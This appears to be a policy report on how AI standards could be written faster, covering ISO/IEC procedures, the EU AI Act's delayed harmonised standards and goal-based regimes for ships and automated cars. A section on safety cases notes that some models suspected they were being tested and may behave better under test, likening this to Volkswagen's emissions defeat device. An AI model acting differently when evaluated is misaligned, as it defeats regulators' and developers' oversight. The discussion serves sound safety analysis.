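ISO and the IEC can skip parts of their normal procedure in several ways. The European Union has gone further for AI, because a law was about to take effect without the standards that companies needed to comply with it. European standards bodies dropped a vote and asked a small group to finish the most delayed drafts, and did much of this publicly.

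### From proposal to publication

Under the ISO and IEC directives, a project begins with a proposal. The committee's participating countries usually have 12 weeks to vote on it, and enough of them must also promise to supply experts. A working group of those experts writes a draft. The committee's members normally have at least eight weeks to comment on it, and the group then revises it. In the enquiry that follows, all national members, including those not on the committee, have 12 weeks to vote and comment. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can be published at once. If it does need them, members have eight weeks to vote again on the final text, which they can only accept or reject.

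Translation delays the start of the enquiry, the three-month ballot on a draft. For example, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that ISO registered a draft on AI logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation) on 17 September 2025, and that the ballot was due to open two months later, on 18 November.

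The 18, 24 and 36 month tracks set a target for the whole project, counted from the approval of the proposal. The waiting periods are much the same on each track: eight weeks for the committee's comments, eight for translation, 12 for the enquiry and eight for the final vote, or 36 weeks in total. That leaves about ten months for drafting and answering comments on the shortest track, and almost 28 months on the longest. A committee that chooses the shortest track mainly gives up drafting time, so it needs a subject on which its experts already largely agree.

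### The shortcuts

On the fast track, a national member or recognised partner organisation submits an existing standard straight to the enquiry. Like ICAO's direct submission, this route starts from a finished text.

The fast track can still be slow if the text is contested. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted a document of some 6,000 pages specifying Microsoft Office's file formats. National members voted it down in September 2007 and sent thousands of comments. After a five-day meeting to discuss them in February 2008, enough countries changed their votes for the text to pass. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO and the IEC published the standard in November 2008. The fast track took almost two years, about as long as a normal project, because the disagreements that a working group would have dealt with earlier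 all came up at the enquiry.

The term "publicly available specification" covers two routes. In the joint committee that oversees SC 42, the AI subcommittee, an approved outside organisation can send its specifications straight to the enquiry. Elsewhere in ISO, the term means an interim document that a committee publishes after a simple majority vote. A technical specification, the form SC 42 chose for its document on unwanted bias, needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's voting members. A workshop agreement comes from a meeting open to anyone interested and needs only its participants' agreement.

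| Route | Steps it removes | Who loses a chance to object |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track, or specification from an approved organisation | Working group and committee drafts | Committee experts, before the main choices are fixed |
| Interim specification or technical specification | Enquiry among all national members, and the final vote | Countries outside the committee |
| Workshop agreement | All national ballots | Every country's national body, unless it attends |

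A technical specification avoids up to 28 weeks of translation and voting, but the committee's own ballot takes at least eight weeks, so it saves at most about five months. It also lacks the approval of most of ISO's 170 members. For SC 42, the countries left out are mainly those that could not spare experts for the committee, and the enquiry was their only chance to vote. Governments may also have less reason to follow such a document, since it is doubtful that a workshop agreement would meet the WTO's principles for international standards.

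### Standards from before ChatGPT

According to the ITU's summary, Chris Meserole complained that ISO and the IEC took four to five years to produce their AI risk management standard. He could have meant either of two documents. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, came out in February 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard to which companies can seek certification, followed that December. SC 42 first met in April 2018, just under five years before the guidance appeared and five years and eight months before the management standard. These intervals are upper limits on the development times, because the committee did not begin both projects on its first day. If Meserole meant ISO/IEC 42001, his figure presumably includes discussion before the formal project began, which the official tracks do not count.

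Companies also needed supporting documents for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and the IEC published the requirements for bodies that certify against the standard only in 2025. That November, according to ETUC, SC 42 was still working on implementation guidance and a handbook for small firms. The text of a standard on AI transparency was ready by then, but administrative delays had held up its publication.

SC 42's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and its framework for describing machine-learning systems, ISO/IEC 23053, both date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The committee has responded with amendments and separate documents, which leave the older texts in force. ETUC reports that in October 2025 the committee planned to amend both standards for terms related to agentic AI. Other projects cover the risks of generative AI, the quality of the data it produces and the testing of systems that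 answer written prompts with text.

This approach lets companies keep using definitions that other standards depend on, but it has not been fast. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed the guidance on generative AI risks as under development in July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The delay did not come from a lack of activity, since SC 42 had by then published 44 standards and had 48 in progress.

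### The European request and the missed deadlines

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, to write these standards. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee the two organisations had set up in 2021.

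The experts had 23 months, until April 2025, to write the standards. But the EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024, so for the first 14 months they were working from a text that could still change. They then had nine months to fit their drafts to the final version.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. Sources differ on the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national governments by the committee's secretary, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the earlier one would have allowed only two months from the request. By the end of August 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the requested standards.

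In the presentation, the secretary blamed the delays on technical complexity, the time needed for consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. These explanations come from people close to the process, who may be inclined to stress how hard the task was. There is other evidence of strain, however. ETUC reports that in spring 2025 the committee had a policy paper with tips for experts on managing stress from their workload. Smith also points out that revising the European cement standard has taken more than a decade, so long delays are not unique to AI.

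A European Commission review suggests that the content of the draft standards was a bigger problem than slow voting. About a dozen officials examined the drafts in February 2025. In its reply to a later inquiry, the Commission says they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. An earlier vote would have produced standards that the Commission might have refused to cite in the Official Journal.

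The committee also could not simply adopt an international standard, although agreements between the European and international bodies allow it. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system, because the standard and the Act differ in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas in the AI Act it means the probability and severity of harm. A bank could manage the risk that a lending system loses it money and still treat applicants unfairly. Europe therefore needed a separate standard, EN 18286, even though the international one was already finished.

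### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC first tried milder steps, such as shorter administrative processing and extra resources. On 30 September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new projects for the committee unless they served the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. It freed experts' time, but the committee could not start a project on a new kind of AI system outside the request.

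Two weeks later the boards adopted what they called an exceptional package. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes its two main parts:

- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments, before the public enquiry.
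- If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without the usual formal vote. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, and start preparing that version immediately after publication.

The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

ISO can skip the second vote on drafts that need no technical changes because members have already approved the text to be published. The European measure also skips a vote, but under it a country could vote yes while asking for an important correction and see the text published without that correction. The time saved is modest, since a formal vote normally takes about two months.

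The drafting group could save more time, because it addresses the stage where the drafts were stuck. It also reduces legitimacy more, because experts outside the group can comment only after others have settled the structure and most of the wording.

ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups objected, and that the committee's chair took their concerns into account when drawing up a plan for applying the measures. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among hundreds of experts from 35 countries over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith thinks these debates reflected a real conflict between meeting the legal deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

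CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. They also stressed that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This is true, but some can use the enquiry more easily than others. In January 2026, a trade union presentation at a CEN-CENELEC event noted that unions have no vote of their own and must work through the 34 national bodies, though they do not have an expert for each (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It described their separate right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". According to the Commission, ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, or less than €11,000 per national body.

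### The complaint about transparency

The small drafting group made an existing dispute more pressing. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy of the committee's work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the process of writing them should be as open as other law-making. It also claimed that large technology companies dominated the committee.

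In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the standards bodies closely. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. But the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not subject to the same duty of openness. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it held no record of whom the experts worked for.

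The Commission answered the claim of corporate dominance by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is hard to interpret because the independents may include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know those consultants' interests. A headcount also does not show who does most of the drafting. Industry involvement is legitimate in itself, since companies have much of the technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards, but outsiders cannot check whether it is balanced.

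On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing experts' affiliations would take little time compared with drafting a standard, and it would make a small drafting group easier to defend because outsiders could see which organisations its experts came from.

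### One standard by December 2026

EN 18286 is the only standard from the request that has full legal effect so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 as the first standard to support the AI Act. Companies gained the presumption of compliance only in October, when the Official Journal cited the standard. The dates of adoption and citation below come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

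| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | |
| Working group agrees on the draft | 14 October 2025 | About 29 months |
| Public enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 100 days |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 171 days |
| Official Journal cites it | 14 October 2026 | 94 days |

Reaching a first agreed draft took about 29 of the 41 months. Dropping the formal vote would shorten the total by about 5% if it saves two months. EN 18286 is also weak evidence that the small drafting group helps, because the working group had unanimously agreed on the standard's text before the boards adopted the measures.

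The 171 days after the enquiry suggest that the committee did not leave all comments for the next version. According to ETUC, the committee had adopted a calendar in November 2025 with strict time limits for resolving comments, which implies that it meant to resolve at least some before publication.

The other standards are further behind. While EN 18286 was at enquiry, CEN-CENELEC wrote in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* that it expected the draft on risk management to follow soon. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN, shows that the German enquiry on that draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, opening nearly eight months after the enquiry on EN 18286 had closed. On 21 October the European Parliament's research service described all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still in development. CEN and CENELEC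 will almost certainly miss their fourth-quarter target for most of them.

If the remaining stages of the risk management standard take as long as they did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC will adopt it around the beginning of May 2027, and its reference will appear in the Official Journal in early August. None of this work sets standards specifically for frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and had instead referred their developers to a voluntary code of practice.

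### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the requirements.

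| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some effects of the postponement will last beyond these dates, because a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in autumn 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would have covered it under the original timetable. Developers who often update their systems will benefit less from this exemption.

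The Commission had proposed that the requirements apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU chose fixed dates instead.

That choice affects the incentives to delay. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that wanted to avoid the requirements could have gained from slow drafting, at least until the latest dates in the proposal. With fixed dates, the requirements apply whether or not a standard exists, and without one the company has to find its own way to prove compliance. In the war-of-attrition model, a company now loses more by waiting. But legislators have already postponed the requirements once because standards were late, and companies may expect them to do it again.

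The new dates also leave less time than they appear to. EN 18286 needed 265 days from the close of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard whose enquiry closes after the middle of March 2027 would come too late for the December deadline. Companies also need time to apply the standard. The Omnibus adds to the work by requiring the Commission to request further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together.

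### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard.

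Common specifications replace agreement among national standards bodies with a decision by the Commission and governments. The loss of legitimacy may be smaller than it first appears, because governments answer to voters and the experts in a technical committee do not. The greater risk is to quality, because common specifications would be much faster only if Commission officials could settle technical questions that hundreds of experts have struggled with for years, or were willing to leave them open.

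The European Commission has so far not adopted common specifications. In April 2025 a spokesperson mentioned temporary "alternative solutions" if standards were late, Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans for common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write, but it does not give companies the presumption of compliance.

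The power may be useful even if the Commission never uses it. A committee member who blocks a draft hoping for no rule has less to gain if the Commission can then write one. This works only if members believe the Commission would act, and its statement in February probably made the threat less credible.

### Zero drafts and AI-assisted drafting

Most of the shortcuts so far remove a vote or a consultation, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the drafting. In 2025 it began a pilot in which it collects ideas from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. The pilot's first subjects included documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing of AI systems.

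A zero draft could save time by giving the working group a text to start from. All the later comment stages and votes remain, and people who cannot afford to join a committee can contribute early. However, a US agency writes the first version and decides which suggestions to include, so other countries may treat it as an American proposal. There is no good evidence yet of how many months the method saves. The European experience is a reason for caution about the savings, since JTC 21 had provisional drafts of six standards by February 2025 but was still far from finishing most of them.

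Evidence for AI drafting tools is just as limited. Models can already produce a plausible first draft within minutes, but a committee spends much of its time deciding what the text should require. METR's poor results with AI-designed tests also suggest that committees should not rely on AI for the hardest technical parts. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work, so experts presumably could not paste a draft into a public chatbot.

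AI seems more promising for routine work that supports drafting. It could sort thousands of enquiry comments by subject, or find places where two standards define a term differently, a problem related to those the Commission found in the European drafts. Translation may offer the clearest time saving. If AI had cut the two-month wait before the ballot on AI logging to two weeks, the project would have saved about six weeks without anyone losing a vote or a chance to comment.

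## Standards that fix the goal and leave the means open

Standards bodies can also write texts that rarely need changing. A goal-based standard specifies the required result and lets those who must comply choose how to achieve it. A developer that finds a better method can switch to it without waiting for a committee to amend the standard. In return, the developer has to argue that its system achieves the result, and a regulator or auditor checks the argument.

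### One requirement in three forms

Suppose a committee wants to stop AI agents from destroying their users' data. It could write the requirement in three ways.

| Form | Requirement | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The agent must ask a person to confirm before it deletes a file | Whether the confirmation step exists |
| Performance-based | The agent must destroy data without permission in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks | Test results |
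| Management-based | The developer must work out how the agent could destroy data, introduce controls, test them before each release and investigate failures | Plans and records, and whether staff follow them |

The prescriptive rule is easy to follow and to check, and it works while an agent deletes five files a day. But once the agent makes thousands of changes an hour, the person will click "yes" without reading, and the agent may destroy data by overwriting it, which the rule does not cover.

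The performance-based rule covers overwriting too, but someone has to measure the failure rate. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the limit, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it. The number of tasks required is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 tasks without a failure. If each task took an hour, 300 copies of the agent would need about six weeks, by which time the developer might have released its next model. The result would also hold only for users whose tasks resembled those in the test.

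A management-based rule avoids this problem. Coglianese and Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that such rules suit industries where firms differ a lot and regulators struggle to measure the outcome. AI fits that description. But a firm can complete every required step and still sell a bad product. These rules can also take years to write, as ISO/IEC 42001 did.

Goal-based standards often combine a loosely worded result with management duties. Here, the standard might require that the agent pose no unreasonable risk to users' data and that the developer show why it poses no such risk.

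### The IMO's five tiers

In the 1990s the Maritime Safety Committee of the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, recognised that prescriptive rules could not cope with new ship designs, according to IMO's *Goal-based standards*. The framework it later developed has five tiers:

1. **Goals**, for example that a ship should be safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life.
2. **Functional requirements**, which break the goals down. For large oil tankers and bulk carriers, these include a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions.
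3. **Verification**, in which auditors check that the detailed rules in the fourth tier meet the goals and functional requirements.
4. **Detailed rules**, written mainly by classification societies, the private organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them.
5. **Industry standards and practices** for building and operating ships.

Governments agree at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) on what a hull must withstand, and a classification society works out how thick the steel has to be. If a better steel becomes available, the society can change its rules without an IMO vote.

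IMO took seven and a half years to adopt goal-based standards for ship construction. According to its *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 87th session* (2010), the Bahamas and Greece proposed them in November 2002. The committee approved the goals and functional requirements in May 2006, subject to adjustments, but Marine Link's *IMO Makes Progress on Goal Based Standards* (2006) reported that it had yet to settle how to verify compliance. The committee adopted the whole package in May 2010, and the standards applied to ships ordered from July 2016. The goals took three and a half years, and the rest, including verification, took another four. Auditors then examined the rules of 12 classification societies, and IMO confirmed that all of them conformed.

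The IMO still uses the goals it set in its 2010 construction standards, although it has since revised its guidelines for the audits. Hulls are a favourable case for lasting goals, however, because waves and steel behave much as they did in 2010.

### A code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the committee adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July. It applies to cargo ships that can carry out functions such as navigation by remote control or without human intervention. Only the third part of the code, on functions such as navigation and firefighting, sets goals. The committee's report describes the first two parts, which cover matters such as certificates, risk assessment and staffing, as prescriptive, although the IMO calls the whole code goal-based.

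The chapter on navigation, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), shows how the levels fit together:

| Level | Text on collisions, in summary |
|---|---|
| Goal | Provide for safe navigation |
| Functional requirement | The navigation system must have a means of preventing collisions and groundings, in line with the international collision regulations |
| Expected performance | Changes of course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits, and should not create another intolerable risk |

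An engineer could meet these requirements with a neural network or conventional software, and with whatever mix of radar and cameras works best. The code also does not specify how many minutes before a possible collision counts as "timely".

The shipowner or builder settles such points with the maritime administration of the flag state, the country that registers the ship. The owner or builder first describes what the ship will do and under what conditions, such as the worst weather and densest traffic it can handle. They then assess the risks and agree with the administration on the criteria for judging the ship. Tests follow, and simulation cannot replace full-scale trials. Throughout, the ship is judged against the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

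Even after approval, a software update that may affect the system's compatibility, security or stability can require another survey, and if the original assumptions change, the applicant has to repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. If ships' software changed as often as frontier models do, owners might face one survey after another, and the administration would have a backlog even though the code itself stayed up to date.

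In 2018 the IMO began to examine how its rules should treat autonomous ships, according to U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Its voluntary code is due to be followed by a binding version, which IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says will be drafted in 2028, adopted by 1 July 2030 and in force on 1 January 2032. Governments are meant to gather experience with the voluntary code first. In May the working group ran out of time to discuss how governments should do this, and the committee postponed the discussion to its December session. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

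### Driverless cars and the safety case

UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must run an audited system for managing safety, and monitor and report how their cars perform on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the cars must also drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk.

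To show this, the manufacturer has to present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm article, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. It starts with a claim, such as that the car can handle junctions in the city where it will operate. The manufacturer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects cyclists at night, and supports each with evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. According to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

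One reason to avoid a simple pass mark is the amount of driving needed to show that a car meets it. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

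Safety cases have a mixed record. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A company that writes a safety case for a product it wants to sell is also tempted to look for evidence that the product is safe, so the method depends on a reviewer who looks for evidence of danger.

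The forum adopted the driving rules under two agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the 1958 agreement has 62 parties, and that a car approved in one of them can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The version under the 1958 agreement is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation will enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, which would take 13 countries. The secretary of the group that prepared the rules expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

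### How much time goals save

In 2022, organisations representing aircraft manufacturers, airports, air traffic controllers and providers of air navigation services asked ICAO's Assembly to make both new and existing standards focus on outcomes. ICCAIA, ACI, IFATCA and CANSO's *Policymaking and Processes for Innovation* gives the example of requirements based on an aircraft's mass, which assume that mass reflects the kind of flying it does. That assumption fails for new types of aircraft, so ICAO would have to keep changing the thresholds. The paper suggests defining an aircraft's purpose and risk instead. Manufacturers have an interest in flexible rules, but the paper also asks for strong oversight and reporting.

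The record so far suggests that goals do not make the first agreement any quicker.

| Goal-based text | Start of work | Adoption | Date it binds or applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship construction standards | November 2002 | May 2010 | July 2016 |
| Autonomous ships code | 2018 | May 2026, as a voluntary code | January 2032, if the plan holds |
| Automated driving rules | About 2016 | June 2026 | January 2027, if too few parties object |

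How long the driving rules took depends on whether the groundwork is counted. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) distinguishes a decade of groundwork from two years of intensive drafting. Even the drafting alone took as long as ICAO says it typically needs to adopt a standard. All three subjects were new or difficult, so prescriptive texts might have taken longer.

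Standards that fix only the goal can save work only later, when the technology changes and the text does not have to. When the forum adopted the driving rules, it also had to amend about 90 existing vehicle regulations because they assumed that every car has a driver. The amendments made them work for automated cars, including cars without a steering wheel or pedals. A goal such as "the occupants can stop the vehicle safely" would have needed no amendment.

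But the new rules are not very stable either. In October 2026, before they had entered into force, the European Commission proposed amendments, including a requirement for an emergency plan for failures affecting a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs lists them under "Phase 2"). Experts were still working on a separate guide to what the rules mean and what evidence manufacturers should provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

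The EU's AI Act, which is also goal-based, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Legislators had agreed on the goals by 2024, but this moved the delay to the harmonised standards that were to supply the detail. Those standards were late, which is partly why legislators later postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

### When a goal says too little

The IMO wants goal-based standards to last, whatever the technology, and to be specific enough to rule out differing interpretations. It is hard to achieve both. The autonomous ships code defines an "intolerable risk" as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. That definition will never go out of date, but it does not help an engineer decide how close a ship may pass to a ferry.

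A numerical limit would help, but the committee would have to revise it as quickly as companies changed the way they used AI. Under a limit of one data loss in 100,000 tasks, a company whose agents do 100 tasks a day could expect a loss about once every three years. If cheaper and faster agents let it run 10,000 tasks a day, it could expect one every ten days, with every agent still meeting the standard. Longer tasks would also change what the limit means, since an agent that works for a week has more opportunities to do damage than one that works for an hour.

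People who work on AI standards disagree about how detailed the standards should be. At a panel in India in February 2026, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum argued that process standards would remain useful as models advanced, while specific evaluations would need updating. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind expected regulators to prefer a concrete minimum bar to very abstract criteria, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). These views are compatible if a process standard refers to a test that someone else keeps current, but then the standard's requirements depend on the content of that test.

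Insurers have reason to want more detailed standards. Trout and colleagues call for prescriptive standards for AI agents, modelled on those of Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. An underwriter who has to set a price quickly can check whether an agent has a particular safeguard more easily than whether its developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. Small firms may also want more detail, because they are less able than large developers to pay a team to write a safety case and might prefer a list of things to do.

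### Tests that models can recognise

A safety case for a frontier model must give reason to believe that the model will not cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer might use. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause such harm. If it is able, the developer can argue that outside controls, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent the harm. If the controls might fail, the developer has to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it would behave well even when it could do otherwise.

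As AI improves, developers have to move along this sequence. A developer can argue that a weak model poses little hacking risk by showing that it fails tests of hacking skills. Once a model can break into a well-defended network, the developer needs different evidence and regulators need to know how to judge it, however well the committee worded the goal.

Tests meant to show that a model can't do something also become less useful as models improve. METR, for example, ran short of long tasks. A goal-based standard that names a test becomes outdated when the test does, but a standard that names none lets each developer choose a test that suits its own model.

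Another problem with evidence of trustworthiness is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Several recent models have written during safety tests that they suspected this.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a regulator cannot assume that its behaviour will be the same in both. Car regulators learned this in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The emissions limit was a clear performance standard, and the cars passed. Engineers had designed that deception, and investigators exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model may behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it, and its developer may not know whether it does.

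The driving rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to monitor cars in service. Developers could do the same for AI agents, and incidents in real use would be harder to dismiss as artefacts of a test. But monitoring detects problems after release, which is acceptable for an agent that occasionally misfiles an invoice but much less so for one that could help someone attack a power grid.

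### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure of performance-based rules was in housing. New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local rules with a national code that specified how buildings should perform. Walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could follow an officially approved solution or propose an alternative and persuade the local council or a private certifier that it would work.

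Over the following decade, many builders put up houses with plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, often with no eaves to keep rain off the walls. Water got in through cracks and badly sealed windows, and it could not drain or dry out because there was no gap behind the cladding. Many frames rotted because their timber was untreated. The damage stayed hidden inside the walls for years after inspectors had approved the houses.

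In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

An official inquiry led by Don Hunn had already concluded in 2002 that the failure was systemic, with faults in design, materials, workmanship and inspection. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) emphasizes accountability. The code had given builders more freedom without ensuring that anyone was accountable for the results. Private certifiers competed for the builders' business, so they had little reason to be strict.

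The performance-based code let new designs spread quickly, before anyone knew how they would age, but it was not the only cause of New Zealand's leaky houses. Vancouver had a very similar crisis with leaky apartment blocks in the 1980s and 1990s under a more prescriptive code. And untreated timber reached New Zealand's houses partly through the prescriptive side of the system, because the approved solution on durability came to cite a 1995 timber standard that allowed it.

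Defenders of goal-based rules propose three main remedies, and New Zealand tried two of them. One was stronger inspection. The Building Act 2004 required councils to earn accreditation before they could approve building work, and private certifiers left the field. Stronger inspection probably did the most good, but it is expensive, and far fewer people can assess a frontier model than can inspect a building.

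The government also improved its approved solutions. A new version for external moisture scored each design for risk and required a drained cavity behind the riskier kinds of cladding. Builders who followed it did not have to prove anything further. Worked examples like these would help small AI developers in particular, but most firms will copy them, so they become the real standard and a committee has to keep them up to date. New Zealand could write a good one because ten years of rain had already exposed the bad designs, but no AI system has stayed on the market unchanged for that long.

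The remaining reply is to tie the goal to the state of the art, so that the requirement rises as knowledge improves. The EU's AI Act does this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A developer could not defend an obsolete safeguard by pointing out that it was normal when the law passed. But such a clause works only when experts know what good practice is. It might not have prevented the leaky homes, since much of the industry thought direct-fixed cladding was good practice.

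### Who decides that the goal is met

Governments can agree that a car must pose "no unreasonable risk" because each can interpret the phrase in its own way. But whoever approves a car has to choose an interpretation. Suppose a robotaxi causes fewer deaths than human drivers overall but hits more cyclists. A committee writing a detailed rule would have had to debate whether that is acceptable, and cyclists' groups could at least have commented on the draft. Under a goal-based rule, an engineer at an approval authority may decide the question while reviewing a confidential file.

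Under the 1958 agreement, that decision is also valid in other countries. A cyclist in Japan may have to share the road with a car that a German authority approved without the cyclist or the Japanese government taking part in the review. So the method does poorly on the first legitimacy test, who had a voice, even though more than half the parties to the agreement voted for the text and none voted against it.

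A shipowner can choose who decides by choosing where to register. The autonomous ships code limits this a little, because a ship's certificate lapses if it moves to another flag, and the new administration must be fully satisfied before it issues another. But the rule doesn't stop an owner from starting with the most lenient administration. Countries with few experts face a different problem. During the IMO's discussions, some delegations asked it to take account of the limited capacity of developing maritime nations, which may have to approve, or admit to their ports, ships whose software they cannot assess.

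The IMO's construction standards contain a partial remedy. Shipowners pay classification societies, which gives the societies a reason to be lenient, so international auditors check the societies' detailed rules against the goals. Auditors could similarly compare how different authorities judge safety cases for AI and publish the results. This would take time, but it could be done while the products were in use and would not delay the next revision of the text.

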